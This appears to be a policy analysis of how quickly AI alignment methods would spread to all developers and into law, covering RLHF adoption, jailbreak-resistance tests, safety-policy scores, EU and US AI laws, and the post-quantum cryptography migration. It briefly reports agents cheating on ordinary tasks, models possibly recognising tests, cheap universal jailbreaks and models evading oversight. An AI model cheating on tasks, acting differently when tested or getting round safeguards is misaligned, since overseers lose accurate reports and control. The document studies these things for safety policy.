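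The wait is more useful for validation than these estimates suggest, because the promise allows Anthropic to test the new model or use it for safety research. But two weeks is only ten working days, half the time recommended in the European code. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which would be enough for a test of the recommended length and some repairs. Neither period would have been long enough for METR's reviews of the July models to appear.

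A fixed wait also ends whether or not the tests have gone well. Anthropic's 14-day promise, for example, doesn't require a model to pass any test before the company uses it to build the next one. Mills reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. If these employees are right, the models have already failed validation, and the remaining delay depends on how long it takes to find a fix that works.

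## Whether every leading developer adopts a method

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects a method that works at one company to spread easily to the others. He argues that poor alignment limits how much money AI can make, because customers will pay for a system that does what they want. If his own research went unexpectedly well, he says he would release a product that controlled a language model or an image generator by changing its internals directly. He expects that large developers would then offer to buy his team or try to reverse-engineer the product. If he published the method instead, he thinks it would be "widely adopted within weeks".

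Every leading developer would adopt an alignment method if its alignment tax were negative, meaning that the method made a system more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF, the training on human feedback behind ChatGPT, as its main example. RLHF made models less toxic and also much better at conversation and the tasks people gave them. According to the post, every major developer now uses it, including some that hardly seem to care about alignment. The post also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that alignment training improved its large models, while models with fewer than about ten billion parameters lost some ability. If the tax keeps falling as models grow, it could be low or negative near the capability threshold.

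Readers of the post raised two good objections. One pointed out that people who rate a chatbot's answers usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become even more capable, so the overall improvement hides the capability lost by training for harmlessness. Another reader noted that alignment research can make AI more useful on average even if the easiest safe design for a very powerful system is harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. A developer close to building such a system has to choose between those two designs, and the success of RLHF is little evidence of which would be easier to build.

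Public alarm could add to the commercial motive. A company might be unable to sell a very capable system without convincing evidence that it was aligned, and would then want a reliable method as much as it wanted more computing power. But the company would have less reason to use the method on a system it kept for its own research.

### Pressure and inconvenience

In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) offers a simple model in which a developer adopts a sufficiently reliable method if the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from sources such as the company's leaders or employees. Shlegeris compares it to the pressure that gets companies to spend money on animal welfare or the environment.

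A method can be inconvenient even if it doesn't reduce performance. Shlegeris imagines one that requires developers to write their training code in Haskell, a language that makes bugs less likely but has few machine-learning tools. Other methods might need a more complicated training process, or skills that AI companies tend to lack, such as managing large numbers of human raters. A method might also depend on an independent team of attackers whose warnings managers take seriously.

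Shlegeris describes three reasons developers might not use a good method. They might not care, though this would surprise him because he thinks a serious effort could persuade basically all existing companies to do fairly easy things. They might care somewhat but find the method too inconvenient, which he hopes applied research can prevent. Or the method might make their systems uncompetitive, in which case even strong pressure might not be enough.

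He guessed that about 30 percent of the risk of AI accidents comes from cases in which researchers more or less solve alignment in time but the relevant companies don't use the solution. In the same discussion, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25 percent. If all of that risk were accidental, unused solutions would account for 7.5 percentage points of it. These are quick guesses from 2021, but if they are roughly right, adoption is a large part of the problem, and he made them while expecting companies to be fairly cooperative.

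Wentworth's prediction is the case in this model where the inconvenience is negative. He and Shlegeris therefore disagree more about what a successful alignment method would be like than about how companies behave. The methods and practices that have already spread between developers show how much the nature of the method matters.

### Three practices and how far they spread

OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for its API customers in January 2022. Anthropic released Claude about 14 months later, in March 2023, and the Chinese company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, the same month. Meta released the chat versions of Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, in July, 18 months after OpenAI's change. Anthropic, Baidu and Meta all used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train these models.

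The intervals are much shorter when measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, at less than four months for Anthropic and Baidu and less than eight for Meta. This supports Wentworth, who expected that a successful product would be what convinced other developers. The original paper had been public for more than five years, but the chatbots came in quick succession once one of them was popular. Still, adoption took months rather than weeks. Part of the interval also wasn't time spent adopting the method, since Anthropic was already training assistants with human feedback in 2022 but hadn't released one to the public.

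Classifiers that block dangerous requests are a better test of Shlegeris's model, because they cost money to run and annoy some customers. Anthropic switched on its strengthened classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July with a two-stage monitor for biological risks on ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks. OpenAI was only two months behind, though it probably built most of its system independently.

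Other developers were much slower to reach the same standard. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that finding a universal jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. An attack that worked on Grok in every field cost $58 to develop.

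FAR.AI concluded that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against in production. Two of the four developers therefore still lacked adequate protection 14 months after Anthropic's classifiers went into use. In January, Google DeepMind had announced its probes for detecting cyberattacks, so a company can adopt one kind of safeguard and still be far behind its competitors overall. The test covered only a selection of attacks on four models, none of them Chinese or open-weight.

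These results concern misuse by customers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers misuse less important than misalignment and the theft of model weights, and judges companies much less prepared for those two. If so, developers would probably adopt a method against misalignment less readily than they have adopted classifiers.

Written safety policies, which describe how a company will test for severe risks and respond to them, should be among the easiest practices to copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve published policies. By June 2026, almost three years after the first policy appeared, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral still had none, although Z.ai (formerly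 Zhipu AI) and Mistral had made the promise in Seoul.

### A promise is not a safeguard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored those twelve policies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria. The researchers based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 percent, Cohere had the lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

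A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, which covers matters such as who can stop a release and who checks that decision. There, the combined best provisions would score 75 percent, while the median was 20 percent. Writing such provisions requires no scientific breakthrough and very little computing power, but following them could delay a product. This suggests that companies can leave even well-understood practices unused when those practices would limit their freedom to act.

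The scores measure what companies have promised, and their practice can be better or worse. For example, xAI committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft policy, and the final policy, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained them. A policy can also score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. But a company might also have strong safeguards that it keeps private.

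*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, collects relevant quotes about company practices for each measure in the code and lists the measures with fewer than three. This helps identify requirements that few developers have written about. But a quote shows only that a company described a practice, so it is no better evidence of a working safeguard than a published policy.

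The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026. The "current harms" area includes safety benchmarks, real incidents, privacy and military use. The table compares some of the grades with SaferAI's earlier scores.

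| Company | Overall grade | Safety policy | Current harms | SaferAI policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- | No policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | No policy |
| xAI | F | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No policy |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No policy |

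Companies with better policies don't always have better records. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published policy but received higher grades for current harms than Meta, which has one. The comparison is rough, because the current harms grade combines very different problems and each expert chose how to weight them. No company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people, and six of the nine failed.

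The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. In some cases, whether a company would pause now depends on what its competitors do. SaferAI's 34 percent for Anthropic refers to a policy from May 2025, before this change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

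A company that refuses to adopt a method is therefore more dangerous, because its refusal gives the others an excuse to relax their own standards. But a company can do more than it has promised. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

Tests of models' behaviour avoid some of the problems with promises. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is closer to misalignment than a jailbreak. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

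Even models from the same company can differ widely. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated only 8 percent of the time, so a developer may have a method that works on one of its models but not on another. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst. These tests don't show which training methods caused the differences, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested.

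### What slows a method down

The defences against most of the weaknesses that FAR.AI found are described in public, so secrecy can't explain those weaknesses. The strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, which a developer can't replace by reading a paper. This fits Shlegeris's second kind of failure, where companies care somewhat but not enough to accept the inconvenience.

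Secrecy is likely to matter more for newer methods. A full description of a method that changes how a model learns its aims might reveal how a company trains its best models. That information could be as sensitive as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research.

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold details too. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private, and Gray Swan does the same with its test questions so that they stay out of training data. As a result, a developer can't run the complete tests on its own copy of a safeguard. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. A follower might therefore believe it has adopted a method when its version is much weaker than the original.

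Some methods also depend on the model they were built for. A competitor can copy the procedure for building a probe, for example, but has to train its own and choose its own alarm threshold. RLHF was easier to transfer because its main input, people's opinions of different answers, can come from an outside supplier and works with any language model. In 2021, Redwood planned to make other methods similarly easy to transfer by solving the practical problems on smaller models, so that developers could hire people who had already used the methods.

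Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier or monitor meant to run alongside it. The developer also can't recall the model after release. If the model crossed the threshold before its developer adopted a method, adding the method to the next version would not make the old copies safe. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced such models and that researchers think this is narrowing its capability gap with the United States.

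### How much time a follower has

The extra time a lead provides depends on whether the leader keeps going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower reaches the leader's present level in about six months if both continue at full speed, but needs twelve months if the leader stops.

The reason is that the follower progresses in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower has less and less to learn. If its own research has a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

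T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u).

δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The ratio u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up has a u of about 3.9, so about 80 percent of its progress initially comes from the leader. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month gap and 58 percent for an eight-month gap. The gap and the catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured these shares directly.

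Suppose the leader gets a method working on the day its system crosses the threshold. The follower then has six months to adopt the method before its own system crosses if the leader continues, or about twelve if the leader stops at the threshold. The developers whose models broke so easily in FAR.AI's test had not matched Anthropic's classifiers after 14 months, and a delay that long would be too long in either case. American companies are usually only a few months apart, so they would have even less time.

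A stronger follower would also have less time. If it had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it could make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Computing power also grows during a pause. In Gan's example, both countries agree to stop developing more capable AI, but the follower might secretly break the agreement. It would need twelve months to catch up if it cheated immediately, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. A long pause gives a follower more time to adopt a method, but gives the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats.

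The same model gives a rough idea of how quickly safety knowledge might spread. In the full version, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan doesn't apply this rate to safety knowledge, but if that knowledge spread equally fast, a follower that started with none of the leader's would have 47 percent of it after six months, 72 percent after twelve months, and 90 percent after almost 22 months.

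Better security could make this worse. Halving the rate at which the follower learns about capabilities lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But if the same measures also halve the spread of safety knowledge, the follower will have only 55 percent of that knowledge when it catches up, instead of 72 percent. The leader can avoid this by protecting its capability research while publishing its alignment methods, if it can separate the two. Separating them is hardest for methods with a negative alignment tax, because anyone who adopts them also gets a more capable model.

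### Is one safe leader enough?

Suppose four developers could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of adopting a method in time. The chance that all four adopt it in time is about 66 percent. If the leader could protect everyone from the other three, only the leader would need to adopt it, and the chance of success would be 90 percent.

Gan's model shows how much this matters. In one version, the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself. If both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent in the first version and 79 percent in the second. In both versions, the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's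 ordinary rate.

Someone who thinks the two versions are equally likely should put the chance of catastrophe at 43 percent. To put it below 25 percent, they would have to be at least 75 percent confident that the first country to finish could end the danger from the other. Gan presents this ability as an assumption, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

A safe leader could help in several ways. Its AI might find and repair weaknesses in computer networks, which would raise the capability threshold for its rivals. The leader might also make the method easier for others to use, or competitors might stop voluntarily. In 2021, Shlegeris was encouraged by OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The recent retreat from pause commitments is a reason to expect less from such promises.

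A leader's AI is less likely to provide enough protection if attacking is much easier than defending, or if the leader doesn't know what its competitors are running internally. FAR.AI expects attackers refused by one model to try several others, so the developer with the weakest safeguards matters most for misuse. Misaligned systems don't choose their developer as attackers do, but a single one could still cause a catastrophe if nobody could contain it.

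Even if the first country to finish can end the danger, the follower can do harm before then. Gan considers a leader that limits its capability research to 2.5 percent of its computing power, to reduce the overall risk without losing its lead. The chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent, and the follower accounts for 33 percentage points of that. A rule that slows only the leader can also increase the combined risk. A cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the risk from its own systems from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent because the follower catches up late, when both countries have very dangerous systems.

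Sharing safety research also helps in this version. If the follower matched the leader's safety research during a 24-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 39 percent, from 7 percent to about 4. Gan's example also suggests that such an agreement would last longer. With assumed values for what each country gains from cooperating, a pause remains worthwhile for both for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they match their safety research. Either pause would give the follower more time than the twelve months it has when only the leader stops, but the follower would have to agree to stop too.

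## How long rules take to follow a method

The time regulation takes affects the implementation lag only if some developer that matters would otherwise adopt the method too late. If a developer would adopt a method voluntarily after V months and a law would require it after R months, the developer's lag is the shorter of the two, min(V, R). If V is 10 and R is 27, the law makes no difference. If the developer would never adopt the method voluntarily, its lag is 27 months, and only its follower gap offsets any of that.

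New York's legislators amended the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in 2026 because they were concerned about developers reluctant to disclose their safety practices. According to the findings in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but not every developer disclosed enough to protect the public.

These policies are a rare case of a safety practice with a known starting date that later became law. The first one appeared in September 2023. California made them compulsory for large developers in January 2026, 27 months later, and New York's requirement begins in January 2027, after 39 months. In the earlier example, waiting 27 months for a last developer with no follower gap would lower the chance of success from 38 percent with no lag to 25 percent, and waiting 39 months would lower it to 20 percent. A safety policy is much simpler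 than an alignment method, and legislators could read several examples before they wrote the requirement.

### The record in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the member governments in May, and it entered into force that August. The original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so legislators added them during the negotiations.

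Those duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but nobody could enforce them for another year. The code of practice that explains how to meet them appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline for it and three weeks before the duties began.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, are taking even longer. Legislators postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the legislators' reasons.

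The postponement was quick. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have started. The same amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

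California's law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then set up a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the new bill as introduced on 7 January 2025. But its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the main safety requirements only in July, after the working group had published its report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill twelve weeks after that amendment. The law took effect twelve months after SB 53 was introduced and almost two years after SB 1047 was, so the time California took to regulate frontier models depends on which dates are used.

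New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The original version would have taken effect after 90 days. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, moved the date to 1 January 2027, a delay of more than nine months.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Applies from | Introduction to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 (enforceable August 2026) | 51 months (63 to enforcement) |
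| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 months |
| EU AI Omnibus, deepfake ban | November 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 12 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |

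The Omnibus and the two state laws each took about eight or nine months from introduction to signature. New York's law took longer overall because it gave developers a year to prepare, while California's gave them three months.

### What the laws require

None of these laws requires a particular alignment method. The state laws mostly require developers to publish a plan, follow it and report problems. New York's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

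The developer decides which safeguards go into its framework, so it could obey the law without adopting a new alignment method. If it includes the method, it becomes legally obliged to use it. It can still remove the method later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates industry best practices, but the developer has to review the framework only once a year. If a method became standard just after a review, the next review could be almost a year away.

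The revenue limit creates another gap, because a company with plenty of investment but few sales doesn't have to publish or follow a framework, however capable its models are.

The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even a company just above the revenue limit takes in about $1.4 million a day. A developer could easily save more by skipping a costly method than it would pay in fines, though bad publicity might worry it more.

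The European rules are stronger. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can examine models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher.

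The power to order changes probably matters more than the fines. If researchers found a reliable alignment method next year, the AI Office could press a developer to adopt it without waiting for a new law. It would first have to conclude that the developer's existing safeguards were inadequate, and its procedures take time. For example, when national authorities ask it to act on an AI system it supervises, it has up to four months to tell them whether it will.

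The Act's reach is also limited. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese company that sells a model in Europe has to comply, but a model kept for a company's own research might fall outside the Act.

### Naming a technique or demanding a result

A law that names a technique is easy to understand and fairly easy to enforce, but legislators can't write it until experts agree on the technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed.

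The AI Act comes fairly close to naming a technique when it requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Developers of systems already on the market in August 2026 had four more months to add the marks. Bengio and colleagues warned in November 2025 that people could remove or forge such marks with relatively simple methods. A company can therefore meet the requirement without preventing much deception. A law that named an alignment technique could have the same problem if models later learned to get around the technique.

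The ban on sexual deepfakes instead focuses on the result. It covers systems designed to produce the banned material and systems that foreseeably produce it because they lack adequate safeguards. The recitals mention refusal training, content filters and other techniques only as examples. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When a better safeguard becomes the state of the art, the legal standard rises without another vote.

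A similar rule for alignment, passed before anyone had found a method, could forbid developers from running a system near the capability threshold without good evidence that it is aligned. Suppose that validating a method takes twelve months after its discovery and engineering takes another six. Under this rule, a reluctant developer could have the method working 18 months after its discovery. If legislators instead waited for validation and then passed a law naming the technique at New York's pace, the developer would not have to use it until 33 months after the discovery.

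The larger benefit is that the developer could not lawfully run its dangerous system while it waited. Such a rule delays the developer's threshold date until the method is ready, so even a long lag need not lead to catastrophe. The rule must cover training and internal use to achieve this. New York's law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a ban using that definition would take effect too late.

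Regulators would also find it hard to decide what evidence is good enough. They can recognise a forbidden image, but researchers don't agree on how to recognise an aligned model. A strict regulator might reject all evidence and halt development indefinitely, while a lenient one might accept tests that a deceptive model can pass.

The original RAISE bill came closer to a rule of this kind, because it would have banned deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law doesn't include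 this ban. Rules about results can in principle be passed early, but this vagueness makes them harder to pass.

Europe's rules for high-risk AI systems show that passing the law may not be enough either. They require systems to be accurate and robust, for instance, but leave most of the technical detail to standards. This moved the technical disagreement from the legislature to the standards committees. The disagreement delayed the standards, so legislators postponed the rules.

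The Commission had proposed a more flexible start date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules would have started within six or twelve months of a decision confirming that the standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. A trigger like the Commission's could be useful for alignment. Legislators could pass a law now that requires developers to adopt an adequate method within six months of a regulator deciding that one exists. Companies wouldn't know the deadline in advance, but nobody knows when a method will be discovered.

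Regulators would also need people who can check the evidence. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual audits by outside experts but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law dropped the audit requirement. Training auditors is implementation work that can begin long before anyone finds an alignment method.

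### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of the US Congress in January 2027. They plan bills that would require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance for lighter regulation.

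Congress could also attach AI rules to bills it has to pass every year. A policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expected and that a crisis might create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

A federal bill introduced in January 2027 that moved at New York's pace would apply from October 2028. If its supporters had to start again under a new president in January 2029, it would apply from October 2030 at the same pace. At least one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks an automated coder will probably exist before then, so the law could easily take effect after AI had begun to transform AI research.

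A federal law could also weaken existing rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law suspended state requirements before equally strong federal ones applied, a reluctant developer could delay adopting the method even longer.

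Federal proposals go further than state laws on some points. *The Frontier Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident. New York's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so it would not have met New York's definition of a loss of control. Near misses are often the only evidence available before a disaster, so a regulator that never hears about them will have more trouble judging whether a method works.

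### Agreements between competitors

Developers could try to avoid waiting for legislation by agreeing not to build more capable systems until they have all adopted a method. In the United States, this might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

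Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different kinds of cooperation. A company can publish an alignment method and let its competitors decide separately whether to use it, which requires no agreement. A joint pause is legally riskier because the companies would be coordinating how fast they develop their products. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle when followers need extra time to adopt a method than when they only need to learn how it works.

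The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since lawyers may advise companies to avoid joint safety talks until the courts rule. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be quicker than an exemption passed by Congress, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. A law requiring every developer to pause would remove the need for an agreement, though it would take time to pass.

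### How fast governments could act after a disaster

Of the rules in this record, the deepfake ban comes closest to an emergency rule. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating the social network X after its AI tool, Grok, produced manipulated sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to this scandal. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and it took effect on 2 December, ten or eleven months after the investigation began.

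Even that pace depended on luck, because legislators already had a bill in progress that they could add the ban to. The Commission could investigate X much sooner because it used an existing law. After an AI disaster, governments would probably also use their existing powers first.

The usual pace of legislation is a poor guide to how governments would respond to thousands of deaths. They might order companies to shut down their models within days, or they might disagree about the cause. After the attack on Hugging Face, a smaller warning, Congress was still far from agreeing on safeguards in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). An incident without casualties may put too little pressure on lawmakers.

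An emergency order can stop developers from using a dangerous system, but researchers would still have to validate an alignment method and build it into a new system. The order would give them time to do that only if people could still shut the systems down after the first disaster.

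## What other technologies show

Replacing today's encryption is the closest precedent for a solution that must be in use before an uncertain date. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect web traffic, software updates and payments. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but replacements for these encryption methods already exist and run on ordinary computers. Robert McEliece published one of the oldest in 1978, sixteen years before Peter Shor discovered the quantum attack. Cryptographers have since designed more practical ones, and most of the remaining work is validation, engineering and adoption.

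### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that migration would be neither easy nor fast, and that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time had to migrate soonest. Under his rule, known as Mosca's inequality, an organisation is already late if

x + y > z.

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long migration takes, and z is the time until a quantum computer exists that can break the encryption. The secrecy period matters because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

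Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, migrating to quantum-resistant encryption takes five, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption is twelve years away. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 15 years, so the hospital is three years late. Anything it sends during the last three years of the migration will become readable while it is still sensitive. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish migrating within two years.

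The migration time y corresponds to the implementation lag L, and z to the time left before the threshold date C. The secrecy period x has no good counterpart in alignment, because a future misaligned system can't do harm through a model that a company ran safely and retired years earlier. Open-weight models come closest, since people can download one now and make it more capable later. Without x, Mosca's rule gives the same condition as A + L ≤ C for a method discovered today. But AI developers don't have a method yet, so they must add the unknown wait for a discovery to y.

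The two cases also differ in who suffers from a delay. A bank that migrates in time protects its own data even if other banks are late, whereas one AI developer without a working alignment method might endanger everyone. But an AI developer can hold back the system that would cross the threshold, while a bank can't postpone the quantum computer.

In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA with 2,048-bit keys by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. No such computer has appeared, which he thought the most likely outcome for 2026. But a cautious organisation that planned for 2026 would have had about eleven years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The first official US standards for it came out almost nine years into that period, leaving about two years to adopt them.

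### The record since 2016

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate post-quantum cryptography algorithms in December 2016. It published its first three standards in August 2024, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). That stage alone took 92 months, most of which went to validation, as cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates.

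| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST asks for candidate algorithms |
| 2022 | US government sets 2035 as its migration target |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| March 2026 | Google recommends finishing by 2029 |
| June 2026 | US order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for important federal systems |
| October 2026 | NIST publishes its final timetable for retiring the old algorithms |
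| December 2026 | Cloudflare moves its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 |

The June order gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems establish encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to change digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) says this moves the government's timeline up by four to five years. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish everything else. An accompanying White House memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), tells agencies to remove as much of the risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030, which allows them to leave some of it in place.

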